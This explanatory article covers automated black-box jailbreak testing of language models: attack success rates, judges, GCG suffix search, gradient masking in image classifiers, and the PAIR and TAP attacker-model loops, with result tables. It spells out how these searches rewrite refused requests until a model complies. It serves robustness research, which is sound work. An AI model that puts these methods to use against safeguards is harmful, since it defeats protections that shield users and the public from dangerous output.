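# Automated query-based jailbreak tests as black-box robustness checks for language models

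## What is an automated query-based jailbreak test?

An automated query-based jailbreak test measures how consistently a language model refuses a request that it should refuse. A program sends the model many versions of the request, collects the responses, and counts how often the model complies. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses *jailbreak* to mean a prompting attack in which a user tries to get around restrictions on a model's output, such as its refusals. The test is "query-based" because it uses only the model's responses, which are all that an outside customer can see.

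Automated query-based jailbreak tests are a branch of red-teaming, the systematic search for a system's vulnerabilities and its potential for misuse. People also do this by hand, but Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) argued in *HarmBench* that manual work cannot explore the full range of situations a model might meet. Testers want to know the model's *robustness*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* as safe behaviour across a wide range of circumstances, including deliberate attempts by malicious users to make the system act harmfully. A count of jailbreaks is only evidence about robustness, so testers still have to work out what finding a jailbreak, or finding none, implies about the model.

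### The parts, and one request's way through them

A test starts from a set of harmful requests, which papers call behaviours, intents, goals or base prompts. Mazeika and colleagues condensed the usage policies of four AI companies into a guide and wrote 510 behaviours that would break laws or widely held norms, 400 in text and 110 with images. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) used 7,826 requests in ten categories of harm to test three Anthropic models.

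The *target model* is the language model under test. Its settings include the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places before the user's text) and the maximum length of a response. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write a response as R = L(P; φ), where P is the prompt, L the system and φ the settings. A result therefore applies only to the settings used in the test. A product may also add filters and monitoring around the model. Franco tested the models without these, so the results probably overstate what an attacker would achieve against the finished products.

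The test also needs a procedure that produces attempts. It may send the request unchanged, apply a fixed rewriting such as an encoding, or use an *attacker model*, a second language model that writes new versions of the request. Attempts are *independent* if their outcomes do not depend on what earlier attempts returned, and *adaptive* if the procedure uses earlier responses to choose them. A *judge* decides whether each response counts as a success for the attack. The judge can be a person, a rule that looks for certain phrases, or another model. A query is one request sent to the target together with the response it returns, and the *query budget* is the maximum number of queries the test may use on one harmful request.

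For each request P in the set, the program first sends P unchanged to the target. If the target refuses, the judge records a 0, and the attacker model uses the refusal to write P₁, which makes the same request with a different framing. If the target refuses again, the judge records another 0 and the attacker model writes P₂. This continues until the judge records a 1 or the query budget runs out, and then the program moves on to the next request. The result for P is a short string of verdicts, such as 0, 0, 0, 1, or all zeros if no attempt succeeds. Because the program stops at the first success, the result shows how many queries it needed but not how many of the unused queries would also have worked.

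A judge can both guide the search and decide which attacks succeeded, and Franco separated these jobs. A fast scorer guided the search. A panel of five models, each from a different vendor, then reviewed every apparent success, and Franco counted only those that at least four models judged harmful. The panel upheld 15.5% of the successes flagged by the scorer in one campaign and 93.8% in another, so judge errors can change a result substantially.

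### What the tester can see

In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and its parameters (the numbers it learned in training), while in a *black-box* attack, the attacker knows little or nothing and can at most send queries. Vassilev and colleagues place a range of grey-box attacks between the two. They regard black-box attacks as the most practical, because they need only the ordinary interface, and white-box attacks as the way to test a system against a worst-case adversary. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, which gives them white-box access.

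Some forms of black-box access give more information than others, and the difference depends on what a language model computes. The model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, x₁ to xₙ, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ). The program that runs the model picks one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. These products quickly become tiny, so people work with their logarithms. The *log-probability* of a passage is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

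Some interfaces return log-probabilities along with the text, which helps an attacker a good deal. Suppose a change of wording raises the probability of a compliant opening from one in a million to one in ten thousand. The model will almost certainly refuse both times, so a tester who sees only text, as Franco did, learns nothing from the change, while one who sees log-probabilities can tell that it made a compliant opening more likely.

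*Temperature* is the setting that governs how randomly the program picks the next token. The model first gives each token i a score zᵢ, and the probability of picking it is proportional to exp(zᵢ/T), where T is the temperature. Near zero, the program always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt gets the same response every time. At higher temperatures, the model may refuse a prompt once and comply the next time, so repeating the prompt is a real second attempt. To save computation, Mazeika and colleagues always took the most likely token, which gives exactly one response per test prompt and makes repeating a prompt pointless.

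A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. In a query-based test, those steps are part of the black box, so a query is still one request and one response, however long the reasoning is.

### Gradients, and the suffix search that uses them

Much of the vocabulary of these tests comes from white-box attacks. The best-known white-box attack on language models is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). A *gradient* is a list of slopes, one for each number that enters a calculation. Each slope is how fast the result would change if that number changed slightly. Anyone who has a model's parameters can compute its gradients.

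GCG leaves the harmful request alone and appends a suffix, a string of tokens that the search is free to change. It needs a number to push down, the *loss*, and Zou and colleagues took the negative log-probability that the model begins its response by agreeing:

loss = −log p(agreeing opening | request + suffix)

The suffix was chosen to make the model begin its reply by agreeing to the request. A request has many possible harmful answers, and targeting a complete one would have tied the suffix to a single request, when the goal was a suffix that worked on many. The method relied on the model usually continuing to comply once it had begun by agreeing.

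Because tokens are discrete, the gradient only roughly predicts how swapping one token for another would change the loss. GCG uses these predictions to shortlist promising swaps. It then runs the model on a random sample from the shortlist to get the exact loss for each, keeps the best swap and repeats the process. The method elicited 99 of 100 harmful behaviours from Vicuna, an open model of the time. Suffixes found on open models also worked on commercial models whose parameters the team did not have, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but only 2.1% on Claude. All of these models are now old, so the figures are historical.

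This method uses the gradient only to propose candidates, then chooses among them by their measured loss. A tester without access to the model's parameters has to generate candidates at random or with an attacker model, and score them using what the interface returns. This is called a *gradient-free attack*. Working without gradients is not always a disadvantage, because a model's gradients can be useless to an attacker even when successful attacks exist, which researchers call gradient masking.

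### Attack success rate at k

The usual summary of a test is the *attack success rate at k*, or ASR@k: the share of harmful requests for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. With n requests, and a verdict Jᵢⱼ of 0 or 1 for attempt j on request i,

ASR@k = (1/n) · Σᵢ max(Jᵢ₁, …, Jᵢₖ)

The choice of k matters a lot, as an invented example shows. A tester sends ten harmful requests, A to J, a hundred times each at a temperature above zero, and the judge marks the thousand responses. The columns on the right give the chance of at least one success if 1, 10 or all 100 of a request's responses are picked at random.

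| Request | Successes in 100 | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40% | 99.6% | 100% |
| B | 10 | 10% | 67% | 100% |
| C | 3 | 3% | 27% | 100% |
| D | 1 | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| E | 1 | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| F to J | 0 each | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **ASR@k (average of ten)** | | **5.5%** | **21%** | **50%** |

The thousand responses are the same throughout. One tester could truthfully report that the attack works 5.5% of the time, and another that it breaks half of the requests. Request A supplies most of the first figure and counts for no more than D or E in the last column. (Picking at random is fair only for independent attempts. If each attempt builds on the one before, the order carries information and the tester has to keep it.)

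If each independent attempt at a single request succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of p = 0.01 and k = 392, where a model that refuses 99% of attempts has a 98% chance of complying at least once.

In real tests, the success rate also rises with the number of attempts. The security firm Gray Swan tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 against *prompt injection*, a related attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred.

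Papers do not always state k, and they may count a search with many queries as one "attempt". Franco divided confirmed jailbreaks by attempts and got 8.52% for an adaptive tree search against Claude Opus 4.8, but 0.17% for a group of fixed rewritings. The tree search made one attempt on each of 7,826 requests, and each attempt was an entire search with many queries. The rewritings made six attempts per request, or 46,956 in total. Counting per request narrows the gap but does not close it, because the rewritings produced 80 confirmed jailbreaks and so broke at most 80 of the 7,826 requests, about 1%.

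### Finding one failure, and estimating a rate

A test can serve two purposes, which require different evidence. One is to show that a weakness exists. A single jailbreak is enough, provided the judge correctly labeled it a success. The requests need not be representative, and testers need not count failed attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from most of their criticism of attack success rates.

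A successful jailbreak proves that a model's safeguards can be bypassed, but it shows little about how much they have improved. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records a *universal jailbreak*, one that works across a range of malicious requests to a given model, for every system the institute had tested. That evidence alone shows no improvement in safeguards, but the institute's experts also recorded how long they took. For two systems released six months apart, finding the first universal jailbreak for biological misuse took ten minutes and a publicly known trick on the earlier system, and over seven hours and a new attack on the later one. People found these jailbreaks, but an automated test also has to measure the effort required to detect such a difference.

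The other purpose of a test is to estimate a rate. Chouldechova and colleagues borrow from statistics the distinction between an estimate, which is the number a test produces, and the quantity being estimated. Here, that quantity is the probability that an attack succeeds on a harmful request drawn from a given distribution, under given conditions. The resulting percentage has a definite meaning only if the tester specifies what counts as success, what distribution the requests come from, and what conditions the attacker works under, including access, resources and method.

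Franco's results show how much the measured success rate depends on the distribution of requests. Across two attack methods, Claude Fable 5.1 complied in 8.19% of attempts overall, but in 45.6% of those involving psychological manipulation. The subcategories ranged from 28 to 599 requests, in line with documented kinds of harm, and a list with different proportions would have produced a different overall rate for the same model. These rates apply to harmful requests under automated attack, and nobody knows what share of daily traffic those make up, so the rates don't support Franco's further argument that millions of interactions a day would yield a steady stream of harmful output.

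A test that finds no jailbreak is harder to interpret than one that does. Willison (2026), a software developer, discussed an assistant built on Claude Opus 4.6 that had withstood 6,000 prompt injection attempts. The assistant had been told not to reveal credentials in response to anything in an email. Willison took the result as a sign that such attacks have become much harder, but he still would not use a system in which an injection could do irreversible damage, because 6,000 failed attempts do not guarantee that the next attacker will fail. Vassilev and colleagues argue more generally that current evaluations may miss vulnerabilities that people with more time, resources or luck could find. A long run of failures can put an upper bound on the attack success rate, but only for attempts produced in the same way, on the same kind of request and within the same budget, and an attacker can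 change all of these.

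## Why can an attack without gradients expose a weakness that a gradient attack misses?

When an attack on a model fails, either the model has no weakness within the attacker's reach or the attacker searched badly. Researchers first met this problem in image classifiers. They published many defences that looked strong only because the tests used attacks that followed gradients, which the defences had made useless. Attacks that used only the classifier's outputs helped to show this.

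### Attacking an image with gradients

An *adversarial example* is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. For an image x, represented as a list of pixel values, the attacker looks for a change δ that makes the classifier mislabel x + δ without changing any pixel value by more than a bound ε. Many papers use ε = 8/255, which is eight steps on the usual 256-level brightness scale and hard for a person to see. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack.

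To find δ, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss L, which measures the classifier's error, with respect to the pixels. This shows which way to move each pixel to make the error grow. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of the full permitted size:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single step of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) with many smaller ones, recomputing the gradient at each step and pulling the image back whenever it leaves the permitted range. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, tried both attacks on an ordinary network that labelled 93% of untouched images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 28% under FGSM and to 0% under PGD.

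Any robust accuracy that a tester measures is an upper limit, because a better attack might push it lower, and nobody can compute the best possible attack on a large network. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, named the shortfall *obscurity*:

obscurity = true adversarial risk − adversarial risk measured with a given attack

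Adversarial risk is the average loss under the worst permitted change to each image. A tester can't compute this risk or obscurity, but can reason about obscurity by asking whether the attack would have found adversarial examples if they existed.

### Gradient masking

In a robust classifier, the decision boundary, the line between one label and another, is far from the image. With gradient masking, the boundary is still close to the image, but the gradient no longer points towards it.

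In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) got around gradient masking using only the target's labels. They sent the target a set of synthetic images and trained a substitute model on the labels it returned. They then used the substitute's gradients to compute adversarial examples, which they sent to the target. This is a *transfer attack*, and it works because different models often make the same mistakes. A classifier hosted by the company MetaMind mislabelled 84.24% of the transferred images. The method also beat defensive distillation, a training technique that shrinks the gradients around the training images. FGSM failed when they applied it directly to a distilled model with full access, but succeeded when they applied it to the substitute and transferred the resulting examples to the distilled model.

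Masking can also arise unintentionally. In *adversarial training*, developers add adversarial examples to the training data so that the model learns to label them correctly. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that when a single-step attack generates those examples, training can succeed either by making the model robust or by curving its loss surface so sharply around each image that a single step no longer helps the attacker. The paper reported the second outcome in a large image classifier, Inception v3. A direct single-step attack on the adversarially trained version caused errors on 26.6% of images, while examples made with the same kind of attack on an undefended network caused errors on 36.3%. On the ordinary version of Inception v3, the direct attack was much more effective, causing errors on 69.6% of images compared with 43.8% for the best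 transferred attack.

The adversarially trained model's gradients were larger on average than the ordinary model's, but less reliable for finding inputs with high loss. Tramèr and colleagues compared this to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designers did not intend.

### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied gradient masking that results from a defence's design, which they called *obfuscated gradients*. They examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference. All nine papers argued that their defences were robust against an attacker with full access, but none proved it mathematically.

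*Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong, usually because the defence contains a step that cannot be differentiated. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.67 both become 1111110000. The slope is zero almost everywhere, with a jump at each threshold. The designers combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy against an attack they had built for it. Athalye and colleagues ran the model forwards unchanged, but replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. This technique, called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), cut robust accuracy to 30%, below the 47% they measured for adversarial training without the encoding.

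*Stochastic gradients* come from defences that add randomness when the model is in use. One defence randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one random draw was unreliable for the next. Its designers had said that an attack over many more draws was computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues used expectation over transformation, which averages the gradient over the draws, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

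*Vanishing and exploding gradients* come from long chains of computation. The gradient of the whole chain is the product of the gradients of its stages, so it can shrink to almost nothing or become very large. PixelDefend, which used a generative model to move each image towards a more probable one nearby before classifying it, had this problem. When an attack used BPDA to approximate the gradient of the whole clean-up process, accuracy fell to 9%.

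Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues completely broke six of them, leaving each with 0% to 9% accuracy when used alone. They partly broke the seventh, Defense-GAN, with an attack that succeeded 45% of the time. The two defences that held were both forms of adversarial training, and their robust accuracies were only 47% and 15%.

These attacks worked by repairing the gradient, so a tester first had to work out how each defence had broken it. Gradient masking does not always have an obvious cause. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes strong masking in models that are fully differentiable and have no gradient-shattering component.

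### Searching without a gradient

A gradient-free attack needs no such diagnosis. Uesato and colleagues used one called SPSA, which estimates slopes from the model's output scores. It picks a random direction v, in which every pixel moves either up or down, and evaluates the loss f a small distance δ each way:

slope along v ≈ [f(x + δv) − f(x − δv)] / 2δ

SPSA averages many of these gradient estimates and takes a step. An exact gradient describes the loss surface over an infinitely small distance, so tiny bumps can make it misleading. SPSA measures changes in the loss over a finite distance, so it can step across those bumps. In Uesato and colleagues' tests, it cut PixelDefend's accuracy from 75% to under 10%, close to what Athalye and colleagues reached by repairing the gradient. Because the two methods are quite different, their similar results are good evidence that the weakness was real.

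SPSA still needs the model's scores, and a defence can spoil those too. A *label-only attack* uses just the final label. *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) describes one that searches for the nearest decision boundary. It starts from a direction in which every pixel moves the same way and uses repeated halving to find how far the image must move before its label changes. It then reverses the direction for a block of pixels and uses one query to check whether the image is already mislabelled at the shortest distance found so far. If it is, the attack measures the new, shorter distance. Otherwise it drops the change and tries another block, moving on to smaller blocks as it goes. The attack succeeds if it finds a boundary closer than ε.

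Chen and Gu compared robust accuracy under attacks with different levels of access to the model. The table shows their results for ordinary adversarial training and for a later variant, adversarial interpolation training. Square is a random search that uses the model's output scores.

| Attack | What it sees | Adversarial training | Adversarial interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 100 steps | Everything | 50.6% | 75.3% |
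| Square | Scores | 52.7% | 69.0% |
| RayS | Label only | 54.0% | 46.9% |

For ordinary adversarial training, the attacks rank as expected, and those with more access to the model reduce accuracy slightly more. For the variant, the ranking is reversed. RayS, which has the least information, leaves accuracy 22 points lower than Square does and 28 points lower than PGD does. The variant appears much more robust than ordinary adversarial training under PGD, but less robust under RayS.

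Chen and Gu partially explain this by noting that PGD and Square both follow a loss function, which can be a poor measure of how close an altered image is to being mislabelled. Distance to the decision boundary doesn't have this problem. Gomes's later measurements on adversarial interpolation fit this account. SPSA left accuracy at 73.0% and PGD at 73.5%, while AutoAttack, a standard package of strong attacks, reduced it to 39.0%. Comparing only PGD with SPSA would have given a tester little reason to suspect this weakness.

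Label-only attacks need many queries. Chen and Gu allowed 40,000 queries per image in these tests, and the results settled only after about 10,000 iterations. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) say that white-box attacks on such images generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, while it is not unusual for black-box attacks to need more than 100,000 queries.

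### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that suggest gradients are masked or obfuscated. They wrote the list for image classifiers, so it may not apply to language models.

A black-box attack that beats a white-box attack is suspicious because the black-box attacker has strictly less access. An attacker with the model's parameters can always ignore them and just send queries, so the best white-box attack must be at least as strong as the best black-box one. If the white-box attack in a test does worse, the tester has not found the best white-box attack, and the robust accuracy measured with it is too high. In the original tests of the thermometer encoding defense, the white-box attack left 80% accuracy, while a black-box attack using images transferred from another model left 67%.

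The same reasoning applies to the number of steps. PGD takes many steps and could always stop after the first, so FGSM, which takes only one, should never beat it. If FGSM does, PGD's longer search has probably become stuck. Random search offers a similar check. If trying 100,000 or more random changes within the bound produces an adversarial example where the gradient attack found none, the gradient attack is missing examples it should find.

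A larger distortion bound should also help the attacker, because it permits every change that a smaller one does. Gomes trained a network on FGSM examples and attacked it with FGSM. Its accuracy was 71.0% on clean images, 77.0% at ε = 8/255 and 88.5% at ε = 16/255, so FGSM was making the images easier for the network to classify. PGD reduced the same network's accuracy to zero.

The remaining sign is an unbounded attack that fails on some images. With no limit on distortion, the attacker can turn any picture into plain grey or a picture of something else, so accuracy should reach zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which applies adversarial machine learning to voting, reports an iterative attack that left accuracy at 16% even when every pixel could take any value, and attributes the failure to gradient masking with the loss function used.

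All of these signs show that an attack is weaker than it should be, which may be due to masking but can also result from too few steps or a programming error. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to look at the images on which only the black-box attack succeeded and work out why. They also recommend scoring each image by the most successful attack on it, so that one weak attack doesn't make the model look more robust than it is.

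The absence of warning signs is much weaker evidence. Gomes objects that the signs are crude and mostly binary, whereas masking comes in degrees. They missed a weakness in one network from the same study, which had ordinary training except for a cap on the size of the training updates. PGD beat both FGSM and SPSA on this network, a larger bound lowered its accuracy, and an unbounded attack reduced its accuracy to zero, so none of these tests suggested masking. But PGD at the usual bound left 11.5% accuracy, while AutoAttack left none.

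Gradient-free attacks can also miss weaknesses. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues reported that the models that defeated these attacks were most often randomised. Surviving a transfer attack is also weak evidence of robustness, since the model used to build the attack may have different weaknesses from the model being tested. Uesato and colleagues describe a model whose accuracy hardly changed under a transfer attack but fell to zero under a stronger attack.

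### Nine defences that compute more at test time

A *test-time defence* does extra computation on each input when the model is in use. It may clean up the image before classifying it, or adapt the model to the image. Such defences are hard to test because they tend to involve long chains of computation and sometimes randomness, and because each query takes more compute.

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-examined nine such defences. It also measured the *static model*, the same classifier without the test-time step. Only this comparison can show whether a defence that started from a robust classifier owes all its robustness to that classifier. The table names each defence after the first author of its paper and gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes.

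| Defence | Reported | Measured | Static model | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Z. Chen | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Wu | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Alfarra | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Shi | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Qian | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Hwang | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Mao | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
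| Yoon | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

(The bound was 8/255, except for Z. Chen's defence, where it was 2/255. Croce and colleagues got 34.5% when they repeated that paper's own test.)

Alfarra's defence shows most clearly what a label-only attack can add. It takes the classifier's first label for an image, then alters the image in two gradient steps to make the classifier more confident of that label. This doesn't change the label, so apart from rare rounding effects, the defended model mislabels exactly the same images as the static model. But it makes confidence high almost everywhere, which flattens the loss and leaves PGD little gradient to follow. High confidence also hinders attacks that use scores, but not RayS, which uses only the label. With 10,000 queries, RayS lowered the defended model's accuracy under attack from the reported 79.2% to 66.6%, the same as the static model's,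 so the extra 12.6 points came from how the defence had been tested.

Alfarra and colleagues had tried label-only attacks and measured 86.0% accuracy both with and without the defence. Accuracy on clean images was 88.0%, so the attacks had barely worked on either model. Croce and colleagues suspect the attacks were misused or run for too few iterations. Even RayS missed some adversarial examples, since those transferred from the static model reduced the accuracy of both versions to 63.7%.

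Kang's defence adds a layer that solves a differential equation, which should settle to the same answer despite small disturbances. The original paper tested a transfer attack by running AutoAttack on the static model, which lacks this layer. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails, and the static model was already fairly robust, so most of the transferred images were unaltered. Croce and colleagues instead transferred altered images with a high loss, even when those images had not fooled the static model. Accuracy fell to 52.2%, against 53.9% for the static model. That gap is only 17 images in 1,000, but a larger network showed the same pattern, with 64.20% for the defended version and 66.56% for the static one. The new layer appears to add no robustness and may reduce it.

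Shi's defence searches for a small change to the image that makes the model give similar outputs for two differently altered copies. It searches at eleven strengths and keeps the best result, which makes inference 518 times slower. The reported accuracy of 51.02% came from transferred FGSM attacks. FGSM was often stronger than PGD in the original results, which was a warning sign. Croce and colleagues attacked the full defence with an improved version of PGD. They used BPDA and averaged the gradients over the intermediate images from the clean-up, so that the attack pushed every stage towards a wrong label. Accuracy fell to 3.7%. Black-box checks would not have been enough here, and the decisive attack used gradients built for this defence.

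For seven of the nine entries in the table, the strongest attack used gradients from the defence itself or from a shortened version of it. Alfarra's entry comes from a gradient-free attack, and Kang's from a transfer attack on the static model. Gradient-free attacks are an easy way to find out that a gradient attack is failing, but they are often not the strongest attack available.

None of the five defences that started from a robust classifier improved its robustness, and four reduced it. Yoon's defence is the best case for test-time computation, because it raised a static model's robustness from zero to 33.7%, but it also makes inference 176 times slower. The static model in Hwang's row reached 49.3% with ordinary adversarial training and no test-time step.

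They say their results do not rule out test-time defences, which they still consider a promising line of research, but they object to how these defences are tested. They ask designers to compare each defence with its static model under transfer, score-based and label-only attacks, then build a gradient attack for that specific defence, and report any gain alongside the computation it requires. They suggest the extra computation could even be an advantage if it forced attackers to use still more than defenders.

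The same mistakes have continued. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, tested a classifier that views each image at several noisy resolutions and combines predictions from its internal layers. When its designers ran an unbounded attack towards the label "cat", the image grew cat-like features, which suggested that the gradients were meaningful. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt a version of the model so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, but the original attack found one only 60% of the time. They then replaced the rule for combining predictions with a simple average and attacked that simplified model. The resulting images worked better against the real defence than attacking it directly. When they also averaged over the randomness and used more steps, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10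 fell from 62% to 11%.

Errors can also make a defence look worse than it is. The first version of Zhang and colleagues' report contained a bug that allowed changes ten times larger than the permitted bound, and one of the defence's designers found it. For the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues saved the final images to disk and had a separate program check them against the original defence.

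## How do the published methods choose their next query?

Gradient-free attacks on image classifiers could estimate a useful quantity from every few queries, such as a slope or the distance to a decision boundary. A language model's refusal contains no such number. Text also can't be adjusted in small steps as a pixel can, because changing one word may have no effect or may reverse the response. The published methods therefore differ mainly in what they use as feedback. In PAIR and TAP, a second language model reads each refusal and rewrites the request. Random-search attacks alter a meaningless string of tokens and use the log-probabilities that some interfaces return to judge each change. Best-of-N, which Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, sends randomly altered copies of the request until one works, without using earlier responses to choose the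 next copy.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) treats most attacks that use feedback as versions of a single optimisation loop. It also distinguishes black-box interfaces that return scores, such as log-probabilities, from those that return only text. A tester with only text can run PAIR, TAP and Best-of-N, but not the random-search attack, which needs scores.

PAIR makes adaptive attempts, meaning attempts that depend on earlier responses. Nasr and colleagues use "adaptive attack" differently, for an attack that its designers have fitted to a particular defence. A tester who runs PAIR unchanged against a new defence has therefore not carried out an adaptive attack in their sense.

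### PAIR: an attacker model that reads the refusals

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), a method modelled on social engineering, in which a person talks someone else into breaking a rule. PAIR repeats the usual cycle of attempt, verdict and rewrite until it succeeds or uses up its budget. After each failure, PAIR adds the prompt, the response and the judge's score to the attacker model's conversation. The attacker model then writes a short assessment of what to improve and a new prompt.

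In PAIR, the attacker model receives its full conversation history, but the target receives only the latest prompt, as if from a new user. PAIR therefore tests single messages and cannot find a weakness that appears only over a long exchange.

A run consists of several of these conversations, or *streams*, which are independent of one another. Chao and colleagues tried streams of up to twelve rounds. Success was most likely in the first or second round, and further rounds added less and less. In streams of more than 50 rounds, the attacker model got stuck in a loop. They settled on 30 streams of at most three rounds each, or up to 90 queries per request. PAIR is therefore less adaptive than its description suggests, because a third of the queries in a full run are opening attempts that use no feedback, and no query draws on more than two earlier responses.

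The main test tried 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, on seven target models. The last column of the table includes failed runs, each counted as using all 90 queries.

| Target | Requests broken, of 100 | Mean queries, successful runs | Mean queries, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 88 | 10.0 | 19.6 |
| Gemini Pro | 73 | 23.5 | 41.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51 | 33.0 | 60.9 |
| GPT-4 | 48 | 23.7 | 58.2 |
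| Llama 2 | 4 | 56.0 | 88.6 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3 | 13.7 | 87.7 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0 | – | 90.0 |

Chao and colleagues say that PAIR often needs fewer than twenty queries. The average over successful runs is below twenty for only two of the six models PAIR jailbroke, and the average for Claude Instant comes from three successes. A tester planning a query budget needs the last column, because nobody knows in advance which runs will succeed.

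The judge was Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Chao and colleagues chose it after comparing six judges with the majority vote of three human annotators on 100 prompts and responses. Llama Guard missed 47% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 7% of the other responses. They preferred missed jailbreaks to false alarms. Each missed jailbreak makes the search continue and use more queries, but a false alarm on any of the up to 90 responses per request ends the run. The result on Claude 2.1 is reassuring because about 9,000 responses produced no false alarms, but those were presumably plain refusals, which are easy to judge.

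PAIR's results also depend on the attacker model and its instructions. Against Vicuna, PAIR broke 88% of requests with Mixtral as the attacker, 78% with Vicuna itself and 69% with GPT-3.5, although GPT-3.5 was the largest of the three. Chao and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5's safety training hindered it and that it was harder to make it follow the required output format. They wrote three sets of instructions, each using a different style of persuasion, and one set accounted for 82 of the 88 successes on Vicuna. A low PAIR score can therefore mean that the target is robust, or that the attacker's safety training or instructions weakened the attack.

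Later work has made the original percentages harder to interpret. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran a small version of PAIR on Llama 2, with at most nine queries per request. PAIR's success rate was 88%, 60% or 8%, depending on which of three judging procedures they used.

### TAP: the same loop as a tree

*Tree of Attacks with Pruning* (TAP), from Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), extends PAIR. Each round has four steps:

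1. The attacker model writes several variations of every wording still in play.
2. An evaluator, which is another language model, checks whether each variation still asks for the same thing as the original request, and the program drops those that do not.
3. The program sends the remaining variations to the target, and the evaluator scores the responses. A full score ends the run.
4. If nothing succeeded, the program keeps the highest-scoring wordings for the next round and discards the rest.

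The check in step 2 is needed because attacker models often drift from the original request. For example, a request about damaging a road sign might become one about repairing it. The target would answer, and the query would be wasted. PAIR is the special case of TAP in which each wording has one successor and the program drops none.

Each branch keeps its own history, so the attacker model refines a prompt using the results of the earlier prompts it came from. The program also uses the scores from step 4 to choose which branches to query next, which PAIR does not do. A response that refuses but reveals some information can earn a middling score that keeps its branch in the search.

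Mehrotra and colleagues tested TAP on 50 harmful requests that Chao and colleagues had selected from the older AdvBench collection. They used nine targets, with Vicuna as the attacker model and GPT-4 as the evaluator. A response counted as a success only if GPT-4 scored it ten out of ten. They also ran PAIR with the same attacker model and evaluator.

| Target | TAP success | TAP mean queries | PAIR success | PAIR mean queries |
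|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 16.2 | 78% | 40.3 |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 28.8 | 60% | 39.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 22.5 | 44% | 47.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 116.2 | 24% | 55.0 |
| Llama 2 | 4% | 66.4 | 0% | 60.0 |

TAP did better on all five, although on Claude 3 Opus it also used twice as many queries. The query averages evidently include failed runs, because PAIR has a mean of 60 queries on Llama 2, where it never succeeded. Chao and colleagues averaged over successes alone, so the query counts in the two papers are not comparable.

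Two further tests on GPT-4 Turbo separated the effects of branching and pruning. Without the off-topic check, success fell from 84% to 72% and the mean number of queries rose from 22.5 to 55.4. Mehrotra and colleagues explain that success fell because the program keeps only a fixed number of wordings per round, so off-topic ones can crowd out all the useful ones. Without branching, success fell to 48%, even though they ran that version 40 times per request and counted the request as a success if any run succeeded.

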